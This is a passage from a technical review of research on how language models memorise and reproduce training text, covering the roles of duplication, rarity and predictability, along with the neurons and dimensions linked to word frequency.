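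They gave each model the first 50 tokens of 1,000 random training documents and drew ten continuations for each. Comma produced the document's next 50 tokens in 2.15% of cases. The rate was 0.9% for passages with one copy, 1.1% for those with two to nine, and 48.5% for those with ten or more. These figures imply that only 2–3% of the passages had ten or more copies, but that they accounted for at least about half of the successes.

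A passage that occurs only once in a training collection may still come up several times in training. The model Comma was trained on two trillion tokens from a collection of about 464 billion, so the average passage came up around four times.

Barmina and colleagues also searched for long matches anywhere in the training data, since a model may reproduce a different document from the one in the prompt. In this test, 13.6% of Comma's outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text. The table shows how many copies the longest matches had:

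| Model and training data | 1 copy | 2–9 copies | 10–99 copies | 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, English | 19% | 24% | 17% | 40% |
| DFM Decoder, Danish | 22% | 48% | 22% | 8% |
| OLMo 3 32B, English | 1% | 28% | 24% | 46% |

*Share of outputs with a long match, by the number of copies of the match's first 50 tokens.*

Most long matches therefore come from text that appears more than once, though usually only a few times in the Danish data. The 1% for OLMo 3 probably understates how much it reproduces from single sources, because its training data often contains several near-identical documents side by side.

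Models also reproduce training text when nobody is trying to extract it. With no prompt, 17.7% of Comma's outputs and 41.4% of OLMo 3's contained a long match to the training data. These matches were mostly licences, code and templates. When the prompt was an everyday sentence absent from the training data, the share was below 1% for every model.

### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, divided memorised passages into three classes. They used a public list of every passage that the Pythia models reproduce, meaning that the model, given 32 tokens, outputs the next 32 exactly. Pythia is a family of transformers with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on The Pile. The models in this study were trained on a version with duplicate documents removed, although many shorter passages still had thousands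 of copies.

Recitation covers passages with more than five copies. Reconstruction covers passages with at most five copies that follow a simple repeating or counting pattern, such as "181 182 183". A model could complete these without having seen them. Recollection covers the remaining passages, which have at most five copies and no such pattern.

The researchers chose the cut-off by comparing memorised and unmemorised passages with the same number of copies. The difference in perplexity between the two groups was largest at six copies and almost disappeared for heavily copied text. Cut-offs of one and ten copies were no better at predicting which passages a model would memorise.

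| Model size (parameters) | Memorised passages | Recitation | Reconstruction | Recollection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 411,448 | 88.1% | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| 1 billion | 1,032,872 | 85.1% | 4.8% | 10.2% |
| 12 billion | 1,871,216 | 83.7% | 2.9% | 13.3% |

*Shares calculated from the published counts. The published percentages for the largest model, 84.6%, 4.1% and 11.3%, do not match its counts.*

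Recitation is the most common category at every model size, but recollection grows fastest as models get larger. The largest model recollected 13.5 times as many passages as the smallest and recited 4.3 times as many.

The list is slightly unstable. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce 10–20% of the passages they sampled from it. Small numerical differences between computers are probably the cause, since a single different token disqualifies a passage.

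Many recollected passages seem less rare than their counts indicate, such as a Bible passage with four copies and part of a court opinion with five. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that the model has learned small differences between versions of such texts, for example between translations of the Bible. An exact count treats each version as a separate text, even if the training data contains hundreds of similar ones.

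They also examined word frequency, measured on tokens. Among passages with few copies and no simple pattern, those without rare tokens were more likely to be memorised. One would expect the opposite if models mainly memorised sequences of rare words. Their explanation is that a rare token starts with a low probability, which makes it harder for the model to output.

The test may partly explain this result, because it requires every token of the continuation to be the model's top prediction. Training on a sentence can raise a rare word's rank without making it the top prediction, as in Song and Shmatikov's models, and a continuation containing that word then fails the test. Prashanth and colleagues cite a machine translation study that measured counterfactual memorisation instead and found that rare tokens were associated with more memorisation.

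### Is recollection a separate process?

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether the three classes correspond to different processes inside the model. They recorded three Pythia models' attention weights, which show how strongly each token draws on each earlier one, and trained small convolutional networks to recognise a passage's class from these weights alone. If models recollect and recite in different ways, the networks should be able to tell recollected passages from recited ones.

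They scored each set of classes by its lowest F1, a measure that combines how many members of a class the network finds with how often it is right when it names that class:

| Classes | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|
| Not memorised, recitation, reconstruction, recollection | 64.7% |
| The best of the other four-class sets | 72.8% |
| Not memorised, reconstruction, all other memorised passages | 87.7% |
| Not memorised, guessed, recalled | 89.0% |

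Recollection has the lowest score in the first row. Dentan and colleagues prefer the last set, in which passages are "guessed" if the prompt largely gives away their continuation, and the remaining memorised passages are "recalled". But the third row is more informative about copies, because it essentially merges recitation with recollection and leaves the other original classes unchanged. That change accounts for nearly all the improvement. Three classes are easier to tell apart than four, but the scores are still about 82% and 53% after adjusting for chance.

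Dentan and colleagues' experiment suggests that attention works similarly whether a passage had three copies or 3,000. They conclude that memorisation from a few copies may be an illusion, and that such passages are near-duplicates or templates that the original rules missed. Their evidence does not fully support this conclusion, because the experiment did not examine the MLP layers, and similar attention during recall doesn't mean that the model stored the passages in the same way. Eichin and colleagues found differences between recited and recollected passages during training.

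### Passages that reappear without further exposure

Memorising a passage after a single exposure would be the strongest case for memorisation of rare text. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, looked for such passages in Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, whose developers published copies saved at many points in training. They chose passages from early in training that a compression program could shorten by less than 20%, which excludes simple patterns. They gave each saved copy 32 tokens from a passage and counted how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn its output into the correct next 64.

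The model never memorised most of these passages. For those it did memorise, the number of edits rose and fell as training continued, with no overall trend. Some passages seemed forgotten at one point and reappeared later, although the model had not been trained on them again.

Duan and colleagues suspected that the passages had been in the weights all along. They selected passages for which the model's output needed more than 50 edits to match at step 10,000 but fewer than ten at some point in the next 10,000 steps. They then made 200 copies of the model from step 10,000, each with a little random noise added to all its weights. The best of the 200 outputs often came close to the passage. The same procedure failed on passages the model never memorised and on passages it had not yet been trained on, so the recoveries were not just the result of many attempts. Drawing 200 different outputs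 from the unaltered model also failed.

This is good evidence that a model can contain more of a passage than its output shows, but weaker evidence that one exposure was enough to memorise it. Their strictest check counted a passage as unique if it shared no run of 30 or more tokens with other training text, so shorter overlaps could remain. The published examples are an automatic message about getting help in Spanish and a website disclaimer about product claims. Both kinds of text exist in many slightly different versions, which the model may have learned from. Duan and colleagues also confirm that repeated sequences make up most of what the models memorise.

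### Redundancy and altered prompts

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Frequency*, propose that redundancy matters as well as frequency. A text is redundant if a reader could work out many of its tokens from the others. They tested about 10,000 passages from the public Pythia list and counted a passage as memorised if the model's output contained more than half of the passage's pairs of adjacent tokens. About 79% of the memorised passages were low in redundancy. When the researchers replaced 30 of the prompt's 32 tokens, the average share of matching pairs fell by 0.6 for memorised passages and by 0.01 for the others.

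The difference in fragility is not very surprising. Passages that were not memorised had low scores to begin with, so their scores could not fall far, and a model can hardly retrieve a passage when almost none of the prompt is left.

The 79% figure has a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for redundancy that cannot produce a value above 2, but they report averages between 4.0 and 4.5. Those values would fit entropy, a measure of how varied the tokens are, which can reach 5 bits in a 32-token prompt. Entropy is high when redundancy is low, so the labels "low" and "high" may be reversed. This is more doubtful still because they conclude in their abstract that more redundant content is more memorable. They also tested only Pythia, and they counted passages as memorised even when the model reproduced only part of them.

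### What this means for the 2019 proposal

Song and Shmatikov's proposal about rare sequences is mostly wrong about what transformers reproduce verbatim if "rare" refers to the number of copies. Most of what they reproduce comes from text repeated in the training data, although the share from passages with few copies grows with model size. If "rare" refers to the words, the Pythia results suggest the opposite of the proposal, since rare tokens make a passage with few copies less likely to be reproduced.

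The proposal is better supported if "rare" means unusual. Prashanth and colleagues found that passages with unpredictable prompts were more likely to be memorised, except for simple patterns. They suggest that an unusual opening identifies one particular continuation, whereas a common opening could lead to many.

None of this refutes the 2019 measurements, which concerned changes in probability and rank, not verbatim output.

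Inspecting trained models cannot show how much of the effect comes from frequency and how much from content, because the two vary together. For example, people copy a software licence thousands of times because of its content. If a model reproduces the licence but not a private address, the cause could be the number of copies, the wording or how predictable the text is.

Comparing passages with similar numbers of copies helps only a little, because the passages can still differ in how easy they are to predict. When Carlini and colleagues tested T5, a transformer that fills in missing words, it memorised at least 6.2% of passages with 138 to 158 copies but less than 5.1% of those with 159 to 196. The passages with fewer copies consisted mainly of blank space, which is easy to predict.

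Researchers would need to know how predictable each passage is to a model that has never seen it. They can't use the tested model's own perplexity, because memorising a passage lowers it. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) therefore compares a model trained on particular code with a reference model that was not trained on it. The reference model also reproduced much of the code, either because it had seen near-identical code elsewhere or because the code was predictable boilerplate. Only the difference between how much the two models reproduce measures memorisation of the particular text. To isolate the effect of copies, researchers also have to control how often each passage appears in the training data.

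## Training experiments that control frequency

Researchers who train their own models can decide which passages each model sees and how often.

### Training with and without a document

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, express the counterfactual memorisation of a document $x$ as

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)]$$

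Here $S$ is a random subset of the data, $A(S)$ is the model trained on it, and $M$ is the share of the document's tokens that the model predicts correctly. The first average is over subsets that contain the document, and the second is over subsets that do not. If models trained on a news report correctly predict 60% of its tokens on average, and models trained without it predict 35%, the report scores 0.25.

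Zhang and colleagues trained 400 transformers of about 112 million parameters on each of three collections (news, general web pages and Wikipedia). Each model received a random quarter of roughly 2.1 million documents, so about 100 models had trained on any given document and 300 had not. The same 400 models could therefore be used to score every document. Training two models for every document would have taken too much compute, and chance differences between the two training runs would have hidden the effect of a single document.

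Widely repeated text scores low because a model that misses one copy will probably train on another. Suppose that a model predicts 90% of a text's tokens if it has seen at least one copy and 30% if it has seen none:

| Copies in the collection | Chance that a model without this copy saw another | Counterfactual memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 92% | 0.05 |

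*Invented accuracies, with each model receiving a random quarter of the copies.*

The real scores followed this pattern. About 38,000 of the news documents had near-duplicates, and among these the correlation between a document's score and its number of near-duplicates was −0.39. Automatically generated reports on stock options, which differ mainly in company names and prices, scored about 0.04. A text can therefore have a low score even if the models have stored it. For example, all 400 models might recite a common software licence, and it would still score close to zero. So counterfactual memorisation and Carlini and colleagues' test of verbatim memorisation can give opposite results for repeated text.

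The highest scores, up to about 0.65, went to unconventional documents, such as text in capital letters, tables and pages that mix languages. Reports of specific events scored in the middle. Zhang and colleagues observed that documents with less frequent tokens tended to score high, but they did not measure the relationship. This tendency did not extend to the hardest documents, which scored low because even the models trained on them predicted them badly.

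The researchers used the same models to test Feldman's idea that storing a rare case helps with similar new cases. They measured how much training on one document improved predictions of another document outside the training data. The effect was strongest between almost identical texts, and pairs with a weaker effect often reported the same event. Documents with memorisation scores above 0.4 had clearly less influence on any new document, perhaps because many of them were low-quality text. These documents resemble the oddities in Feldman's theory, which a learner stores without getting better at new cases. But the set of new documents was much smaller than the training set, so it may have contained nothing relevant to them.

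All these models made 60 passes over their training data and began to overfit after about five. Models trained on far more text, with fewer passes, would memorise less of a typical document.

### Rare words in text without duplicates

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, need only two models to score a passage. One is the model under test. The other is a reference model, which stands in for everything that general patterns can predict. For ordinary text, they used a reference model trained on a much larger collection. They define unintended memorisation as the number of bits that the tested model saves on the passage compared with the reference:

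$$\text{mem}_U(x) = -\log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \log_2 \max\{p(x),\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}$$

If the reference gives a passage a probability of $2^{-200}$ and the tested model gives it $2^{-150}$, the tested model has memorised 50 bits. The score is zero if the tested model predicts the passage no better than the reference does.

The researchers first measured how much a transformer can store by training it on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each chosen from 2,048 equally likely options, so a token carried 11 bits and a sequence carried 704. As the researchers added sequences, the number of bits the model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. At that rate, a model with 20 million parameters can store 72 million bits, or about 102,000 of these sequences in full.

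A model trained on English text can also save space by learning patterns. Once the text exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised less of each passage and predicted new text better. Models trained on the largest collections completed passages from their training data no more often than unseen passages, so their successes came from generalisation. The researchers had removed all duplicates, so this result is consistent with the finding that verbatim memorisation comes mostly from repeated text.

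To see which passages a model still memorised, Morris and colleagues trained one with 20 million parameters on more text than it could hold. They gave each passage $d$ a rarity score known as TF-IDF:

$$\text{TF-IDF}(d) = \frac{1}{|d|} \sum_{w \in d} \log \frac{|D|}{\text{tf}(w)}$$

Here $|d|$ is the number of words in the passage, $|D|$ is the number of training passages, and $\text{tf}(w)$ is how often the word $w$ occurs in all of them. With 260,000 passages, a word that occurs 26,000 times contributes 2.3 to the sum, and a word that occurs once contributes 12.5. (The paper gives the number of passages as 260,000 in one place and 65,536 in another.)

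Among passages with positive unintended memorisation, memorisation correlated strongly with the rarity of the words. The passage with the highest rarity score, a line of Japanese, had the third-highest memorisation, and the model could reproduce all of it from a single token. These results are the best support so far for Song and Shmatikov's proposal about rare words, because duplication cannot explain them.

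However, 17 of the 20 most memorised passages contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. A model trained almost entirely on English can learn little about the general patterns of Japanese, so storing a Japanese sentence may be its only way to predict it. That reason doesn't apply to a rare English word in an ordinary English sentence. The published rarity scores are another reason for doubt. The highest scores are between about 55,000 and 79,000, but the formula can't give much more than 12.5, so the researchers probably left out the logarithm. If so, a word that occurs once would count 26,000 times as much as one that occurs 26,000 times, and a passage's score would depend almost entirely on its rarest words.

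The correlation is also partly arithmetic. If the reference model gives a word a probability of one in four, another model can save at most 2 bits on it, compared with about 20 bits if the probability is one in a million. When researchers measure memorisation in bits, passages of rare words can therefore score higher than passages of common words ever could. This reflects a real difference, since a model does need to store more information to predict a passage of rare words.

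### Why frequent sequences can seem easier to memorise

Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, report what looks like the opposite result, that frequent sequences are easier to memorise than rare ones. They trained sets of models that differed only in a setting, $\alpha$, which is meant to control the pressure to memorise:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{standard}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{sharp}}$$

The standard part is the usual log loss. The sharp part divides every word's score by 0.1 before applying softmax, which exaggerates the differences between words. In a vocabulary of two words, if the right word scores one point less than the wrong one, its standard loss is 1.31 and its sharp loss is 10. If it scores one point more, the losses are 0.31 and nearly zero. Raising $\alpha$ therefore increases the loss most for words that the model currently ranks too low.

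They sorted ordinary training sequences into three equal groups by the average frequency of their tokens. "Frequent" here describes the words in a sequence and not how many copies of it the training text contained. GPT-2 Small received the first 32 tokens of each sequence, and the researchers measured its loss on the next 16:

| Sequences, by average token frequency | Loss at α = 0 | Loss at α = 0.8 | Reduction | Reduction as a share of the first loss |
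|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 32.40 | 27.21 | 5.19 | 16% |
| Middle | 31.89 | 26.58 | 5.31 | 17% |
| Rare | 36.76 | 29.69 | 7.07 | 19% |

Zhang and Emami treat a lower loss as stronger memorisation. By that standard the model memorised frequent sequences better than rare ones at both settings, although the middle group had the lowest loss. But a sequence of common words has a low loss even in a model that was not trained on it. For example, if training lowered the loss on a sequence of common words from 32 to 30 and on a sequence of rare words from 45 to 37, the common sequence would still have the lower loss, but the model would have learned four times as much from the rare one.

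The reductions in the table agree with Morris and colleagues. Sequences of rare words start with a higher loss, and their loss falls more, both in absolute terms and as a share of its starting value. The conflict between the two papers comes from using "memorise" to mean both a low loss and a reduction in loss.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because *Memory Dial* does not measure the reductions by comparing seen with unseen text. It trains the models at both settings on the same data and gives no losses for unseen sequences of frequent and rare words. The sharp loss might help with rare words in any text, since a model tends to rank those words too low. Each run also had only 449 training steps with eight ordinary sequences per step, so a model trained on at most about 3,600 ordinary sequences. This makes it doubtful that a fall of 16–19% reflects memorisation of particular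 sequences.

There is better evidence that the setting affects memorisation of repeated text. The training data included 50 questions with answers from each of several tests, repeated many times. On one science test, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.6 increased GPT-2 Small's accuracy from 63.5% to 73.2% on these repeated questions, but only from 63.2% to 64.8% on unseen ones. The result on a different test is hard to interpret. The difference in perplexity between unseen and seen examples shrank from 5.70 to 0.58 as $\alpha$ rose to 1. The paper counts this as a sign of stronger memorisation, but memorising the seen examples should have widened the difference.

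### Repeating random strings

Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, varied the number of exposures directly. They made random strings of up to 1,024 letters and trained transformers from the Pythia, Phi and Llama 2 families on the same string 100 times. A model can predict the next letter of a random string better than chance only if it has stored the string, so the researchers could see when memorisation began.

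Most models went through two phases. In the guessing phase, a model learned which letters the string used but not their order. Its accuracy rose to the level of a random guess among those letters, which is 50% for a two-letter alphabet and about 4% for a 26-letter one, and levelled off. Pythia-1B reached this level after about eight exposures. In the memorising phase, accuracy rose slowly towards 100% as the model learned the letter at each position. The largest Llama 2 model in the study skipped the guessing phase on ordinary letters because it could infer the alphabet from about 100 letters of context.

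Strings that were easier to guess took longer to memorise. The models memorised strings drawn from alphabets of 13 and 26 letters first, while Pythia-1B and Phi-2.7B had still not fully memorised strings drawn from two or four letters after 100 exposures. Memorisation also took longer when the researchers kept all 26 letters but made "a" much more common than the rest, so a string's predictability, not the size of its alphabet, determined how quickly the models memorised it.

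Speicher and colleagues do not claim to explain many of their results clearly, but a simple calculation suggests an explanation for this one. To pick out one position among 1,024, a model needs about ten preceding letters if the alphabet has two letters, but only two or three if it has 26. Uncommon contexts identify a position with fewer letters. Prashanth and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why passages with unusual openings were more likely to be memorised.

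In *Memorization without overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues found a parallel in real text, where their models memorised nouns and numbers before other parts of speech. They propose, with some evidence, that names and numbers act as identifiers for individual training examples. If they are right, a rare word could help a model retrieve the words around it, even when those words are common. Song and Shmatikov sorted predictions only by the frequency of the predicted word, so they could not have detected such an effect.

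The number of exposures a model needs to memorise a sequence also depends on what it has memorised before. Speicher and colleagues trained models on one random string after another and found that the models learned later strings faster and forgot earlier ones less. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, report the same speed-up with random binary sequences. After training on a large set of these, even a one-layer transformer could memorise a new 100-bit sequence from a few exposures. Larger models needed fewer repetitions. Five copies of a sequence may therefore be too few for a small model but plenty for a large one that has already memorised a lot.

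### When generalisation and memorisation occur

The two phases are easy to separate with random strings because their only general pattern is how often each letter occurs. But natural language has patterns at every level, from the frequency of single words to phrases that occur in only a few documents.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, followed how models learn such patterns by examining over 1,400 copies saved during training. The models included transformers, a modern recurrent network called RWKV and a third type of network called Mamba. The researchers compared each model's predictions with n-gram probabilities, which come from counting short sequences in the training text. For a five-word sequence, the calculation is

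$$P(\text{all} \mid \text{long and thanks for}) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{long and thanks for all})}{\text{count}(\text{long and thanks for})}$$

When $n = 1$, the n-gram probability is the word's frequency. All the models' predictions first came to resemble word frequencies, then the probabilities of two-word sequences, then those of longer sequences, up to the limit of five words. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones declined, especially in larger models. Together, word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity of meaning between a word and its context explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions.

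The test sentences did not occur in the training data, so the models were generalising by the usual definition. Yet a model whose predictions match those from counts of five-word sequences is using something close to stored fragments of text, and with fragments this short, memorisation and generalisation are hard to tell apart. These fragments are less useful for rare words. A word that occurs seven times in the training data follows at most seven different four-word sequences, so in most new sentences the model has no matching five-word fragment for it and has to rely on shorter sequences or on something more abstract.

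Memorisation may depend on patterns. Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, trained transformers repeatedly on mixtures of several datasets. The models memorised each dataset in a distinct burst, and the bursts came in a consistent order. The researchers infer that each burst reflects a pattern shared by the examples in that dataset. Easily learned patterns also tended to help with unseen data, while complex ones did not. Larger models usually memorise faster than smaller ones, but they sometimes memorised later when patterns were weak or absent.

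Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, used an artificial language in which they could calculate how well a model should do by generalising alone. It has 60 words in six categories of ten. Every sentence has one word from each of the categories A, B, C, D and E, in that order, and one word from category U at the beginning or end. A model that knows nothing needs $6\log_2 60 = 35.4$ bits for a sentence. A model that knows the grammar perfectly, but not which sentences were in the training data, needs

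$$1 + 6\log_2 10 = 20.9 \text{ bits}$$

The extra bit is for the position of the U word. If a model needs fewer than 20.9 bits for the training sentences, it must have learned something about those particular sentences.

The researchers trained three small transformers on a million sentences, built from half of the 100,000 possible combinations of A to E. They tested the models on combinations from training and on new ones. Early in training, the loss on both fell together towards 20.9 bits, the lowest a model can reach by learning only the grammar. The smallest model stayed close to that level. The larger two then gave higher probability to the combinations they had trained on, and their predictions of new ones got worse. By the end, the largest model gave nearly every training sentence a higher probability than nearly every new one.

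Memorising the training data perfectly could not have helped these models much. A model that had memorised the exact list of a million sentences would still need $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 = 19.9$ bits for each, one bit less than a model that had learned only the grammar. The largest model lost a lot of accuracy on new sentences in exchange for this small gain. It was also trained on each combination of A to E unusually often, about 2,560 times over a million training steps.

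Wang and colleagues (2026) present their results as evidence against Morris and colleagues (2025), whom they take to hold that models generalise only after memorisation has filled their capacity. But Morris and colleagues compared models trained on different amounts of data, and found that generalisation improved once the data exceeded the model's capacity, whereas Wang and colleagues followed single models through training. A model could easily learn general patterns first and, if its dataset is small enough, memorise the details later. The early overlap in the artificial language does rule out a strict sequence in which memorisation has to come first.

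Both this sequence and the random strings suggest a limitation in the 2019 results, which Song and Shmatikov measured after 30 passes through the training text. The gap between training and unseen text might have been much smaller or larger for the same words after one pass or 100.

### Whether rules reach rare words

If models generalise mainly on frequent words, they should follow a grammatical rule less reliably when it applies to a rare word. English subject–verb agreement is a simple way to test this. In the test described in Google Research's *Evaluating Syntactic Abilities of Language Models*, the model compares a sentence with a singular verb to the same sentence with a plural verb, and has to prefer the grammatical version.

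Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, trained several versions of BERT from scratch to control how often each verb occurred. The models often chose the right form for pairs of subject and verb that had never occurred together in training, which they could not have done by recalling the pair. But accuracy depended heavily on how often the verb form occurred, and also on its frequency relative to the verb's other form. The researchers interpret this to mean that the models learned a general rule but had two weaknesses. A model may not have learned whether a rare form is singular or plural, and it may prefer a form simply because it is common. A model could have either weakness without having memorised sequences of rare words.

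BERT is now an old model, and a more recent experiment asks a more precise question. When a context is rare, does a model rely on the few examples it has seen or borrow from similar contexts? The statistical ideal is to do some of both:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{n}{n+k}\,p_{\text{own}} + \frac{k}{n+k}\,p_{\text{group}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the context has occurred, $p_{\text{own}}$ is how often the word followed that context, and $p_{\text{group}}$ is how often it followed contexts in the whole group of similar ones. The constant $k$ is larger if the contexts in the group behave alike. With $k = 4$, a context that has occurred once gets 20% of the weight and the group gets 80%. A context that has occurred 36 times gets 90%.

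Kapatsinski (2026), in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, tested whether GPT-2 behaves like this. He created 110 new words, divided into groups, with frequencies that follow Zipf's law. Each word begins a three-word string. The second word is X or Y, depending on the first word's group, and the third is A or B. The probability of A depends partly on the group and partly on the first word itself. Kapatsinski trained GPT-2 on 1,000 such strings for up to 50 passes and repeated the experiment with 50 different sets of strings.

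After one pass, GPT-2 had learned the difference between the groups but treated all the words within a group alike. It then began to distinguish individual words, and borrowed more from the group when a word was rare, much as it should according to the formula. It also borrowed more when the group contained many different words. Its predictions were closest to the true probabilities after 11 passes. Further training made them worse, because the model came to rely mostly on the examples of each individual word. By the 40th pass, a word's frequency no longer had a statistically significant effect on how much the model borrowed.

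A rare word's few examples are a poor guide to what usually follows it. If the true probability of A is 60%, a word that occurs twice has a 36% chance of being followed by A both times. A model that has memorised these two strings will predict A with near certainty, while a model that uses evidence from the rest of the group will be less certain.

Early in training, GPT-2 relied on general patterns more for rare words than for frequent ones, the opposite of what Song and Shmatikov proposed in 2019. Later in training, it relied on the specific examples of rare words too, which is closer to their proposal. Their 30 passes through the training data might correspond to this later stage, but there is no reason to expect an LSTM trained on Reddit comments to learn at the same pace as GPT-2 trained on 1,000 short strings. The two tests also differed. In Kapatsinski's experiment, the rare word was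 always part of the context, and the model only had to choose between two very common words. Song and Shmatikov measured how well a model predicts the rare word itself, which is harder because that word has to outrank thousands of others.

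## Units tied to word frequency and to grammar

Song and Shmatikov concluded from their ablation curves that predictions of less frequent words depend more on specific hidden units. If they are right, a search through individual units should find a few that strongly affect predictions of rare words, while predictions of frequent words should depend slightly on many units. Several research groups have run such searches, mostly in transformers.

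### Neurons with a large effect on rare tokens

The best support for the inference comes from *Distributed Specialization*, in which researchers examined the last MLP layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia models. They fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation, which changes the model's final state from $x$ to

$$\tilde{x}^{(i)} = x + (\bar{n}_i - n_i)\,w_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the neuron's activation, $\bar{n}_i$ is its average over a reference sample, and $w_i$ is the list of its outgoing weights. The neuron's influence is the average absolute change in the loss:

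$$\Delta\text{loss}(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|L(x) - L(\tilde{x}^{(i)})\bigr|$$

The influence score uses the absolute change in loss on each token, so a neuron can score high whether it helps or harms the model's predictions. If ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.2 on half the tokens and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half, the average change is zero but the neuron's influence is 0.2.

The researchers ranked the neurons by their influence on rare tokens. Over much of the ranking, influence followed a power law, falling by the same proportion with each doubling of rank. The top 1% or so of neurons had clearly more influence than the power law predicts, and the researchers call these rare-token neurons. When they repeated the ranking for common tokens, no such group stood out.

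In an earlier paper, *Emergent Specialization*, the same team (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) found a similar group of neurons in Pythia-410M. They used a much looser definition of "rare", which included every correctly spelled English word below the median frequency. The group made up 1.7% of the layer, or about 70 of its 4,096 neurons. It was absent early in training and emerged gradually. Some of its neurons raised the probability of rare tokens and others lowered it.

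The rare-token neurons also tend to be active together. If 100 neurons rose and fell in perfect step, one number would be enough to describe their activity, whereas 100 independent neurons would need nearly 100 numbers. In Pythia-2.8B, describing 95% of the variation in activity took about 72 numbers per 100 rare-token neurons and 89 per 100 randomly chosen ones. The rare-token neurons took fewer numbers in all five models tested, though in one GPT-2 model the difference was only 77 against 82.

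It is less clear whether these neurons form separate clusters. The researchers linked neurons according to how much information one neuron's activation gives about another's, then measured how neatly the network divides into groups. Rare-token neurons scored higher than random ones in every model (0.39 against 0.17 in Pythia-1B, for example), but the difference was statistically significant only in Pythia-2.8B. The researchers conclude that the neurons are spread out and not clustered. But because all five differences were in the same direction, the test could just as well have been too weak to detect real clusters.

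Part of the contrast between rare and common tokens may come from the measure itself. If a token has probability $p$ and its score changes by a small amount $\delta$, its log loss changes by about $(1-p)\,\delta$. A neuron that shifts the score by 0.1 changes the loss by about 0.01 if the token had a probability of 0.9, but by almost 0.1 if it had a probability of 0.001. Rare tokens usually have low probabilities, so most neurons will seem to matter more for them. But this should raise the measured effect of all neurons, so it doesn't explain why a small group stands out.

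The comparison is also rather lopsided, because "common" covers every token above the least frequent 15%. The researchers studied only the last layer and left out the very rarest tokens, for which memorisation would matter most if the 2019 proposal is right. They measured how well the models predict rare tokens in ordinary web text, and a neuron that helps with a rare token wherever it occurs is not evidence that the model has stored any particular passage.

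### Units that favour rare or frequent words in general

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), which supplied the ablation measure for the later work, was the first study to describe token-frequency neurons. These neurons raise or lower every token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, so they can have a large effect on rare tokens without holding information about any of them.

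Suppose such a neuron lowers a token's score by 0.1 for each unit of natural log frequency. If "the" is 1,000 times as frequent as another word, their log frequencies differ by 6.9. The rarer word's score therefore rises by 0.69 relative to that of "the", which doubles the odds of the rarer word relative to "the". Every other word of the same frequency as the rarer word gets the same increase in every context.

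The researchers found a neuron of this kind in Pythia-410M. It suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, yet its activity brings the model's output closer to the word frequencies of the training text. They infer that the model would otherwise predict common tokens more often than their frequency justifies. Some of the rare-token neurons may well be token-frequency neurons, since both groups were found in the last MLP layer of Pythia and GPT-2 models with the same kind of ablation. If so, their influence would come from a general adjustment for frequency, and ablating them would provide little evidence about memorisation.

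There are also units that favour frequent words, and in some models very few of them do most of the work. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, examined the final state of eight transformers with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They looked for dimensions (single numbers in that state) with extreme values on at least half of all inputs, and found between 4 and 38 in each model, out of several thousand. They then set these outlier dimensions to zero and had the models predict the next token after 50,000 passages from Wikipedia:

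| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, before → after | Different tokens predicted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 of 5,120 | 43.0% → 34.3% | 7,504 → 11,116 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 of 4,096 | 49.2% → 41.8% | 8,034 → 12,030 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 of 5,120 | 52.1% → 41.0% | 8,317 → 13,320 |
| OPT-13B | 4 of 5,120 | 42.7% → 42.5% | 7,911 → 9,026 |
| StableLM-12B | 23 of 5,120 | 49.4% → 30.2% | 8,029 → 1,821 |

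In the first three models, the ablation made predictions of rare words more common and predictions of frequent words less common. Removing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the outlier dimensions of Pythia-12B, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. Two more models behaved like the first three, but the other three did not (the last two rows show two of them), so this pattern is common but not necessary.

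The effect of the outlier dimensions varies little with context. Even when Pythia-12B predicts "States", they add about 5 points to the score of "the", which the other 5,084 dimensions together have to outweigh. So in these models a preference for frequent words depends on a few units, while the context-dependent evidence for other words is spread over thousands, which is nearly the reverse of what Song and Shmatikov inferred.

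If their LSTMs had similar units, random ablation would have reduced the preference for frequent words too. That would also weaken the rival explanation of their curves, which is that a damaged model falls back on frequent words.

### Concentrated gradients for frequent words

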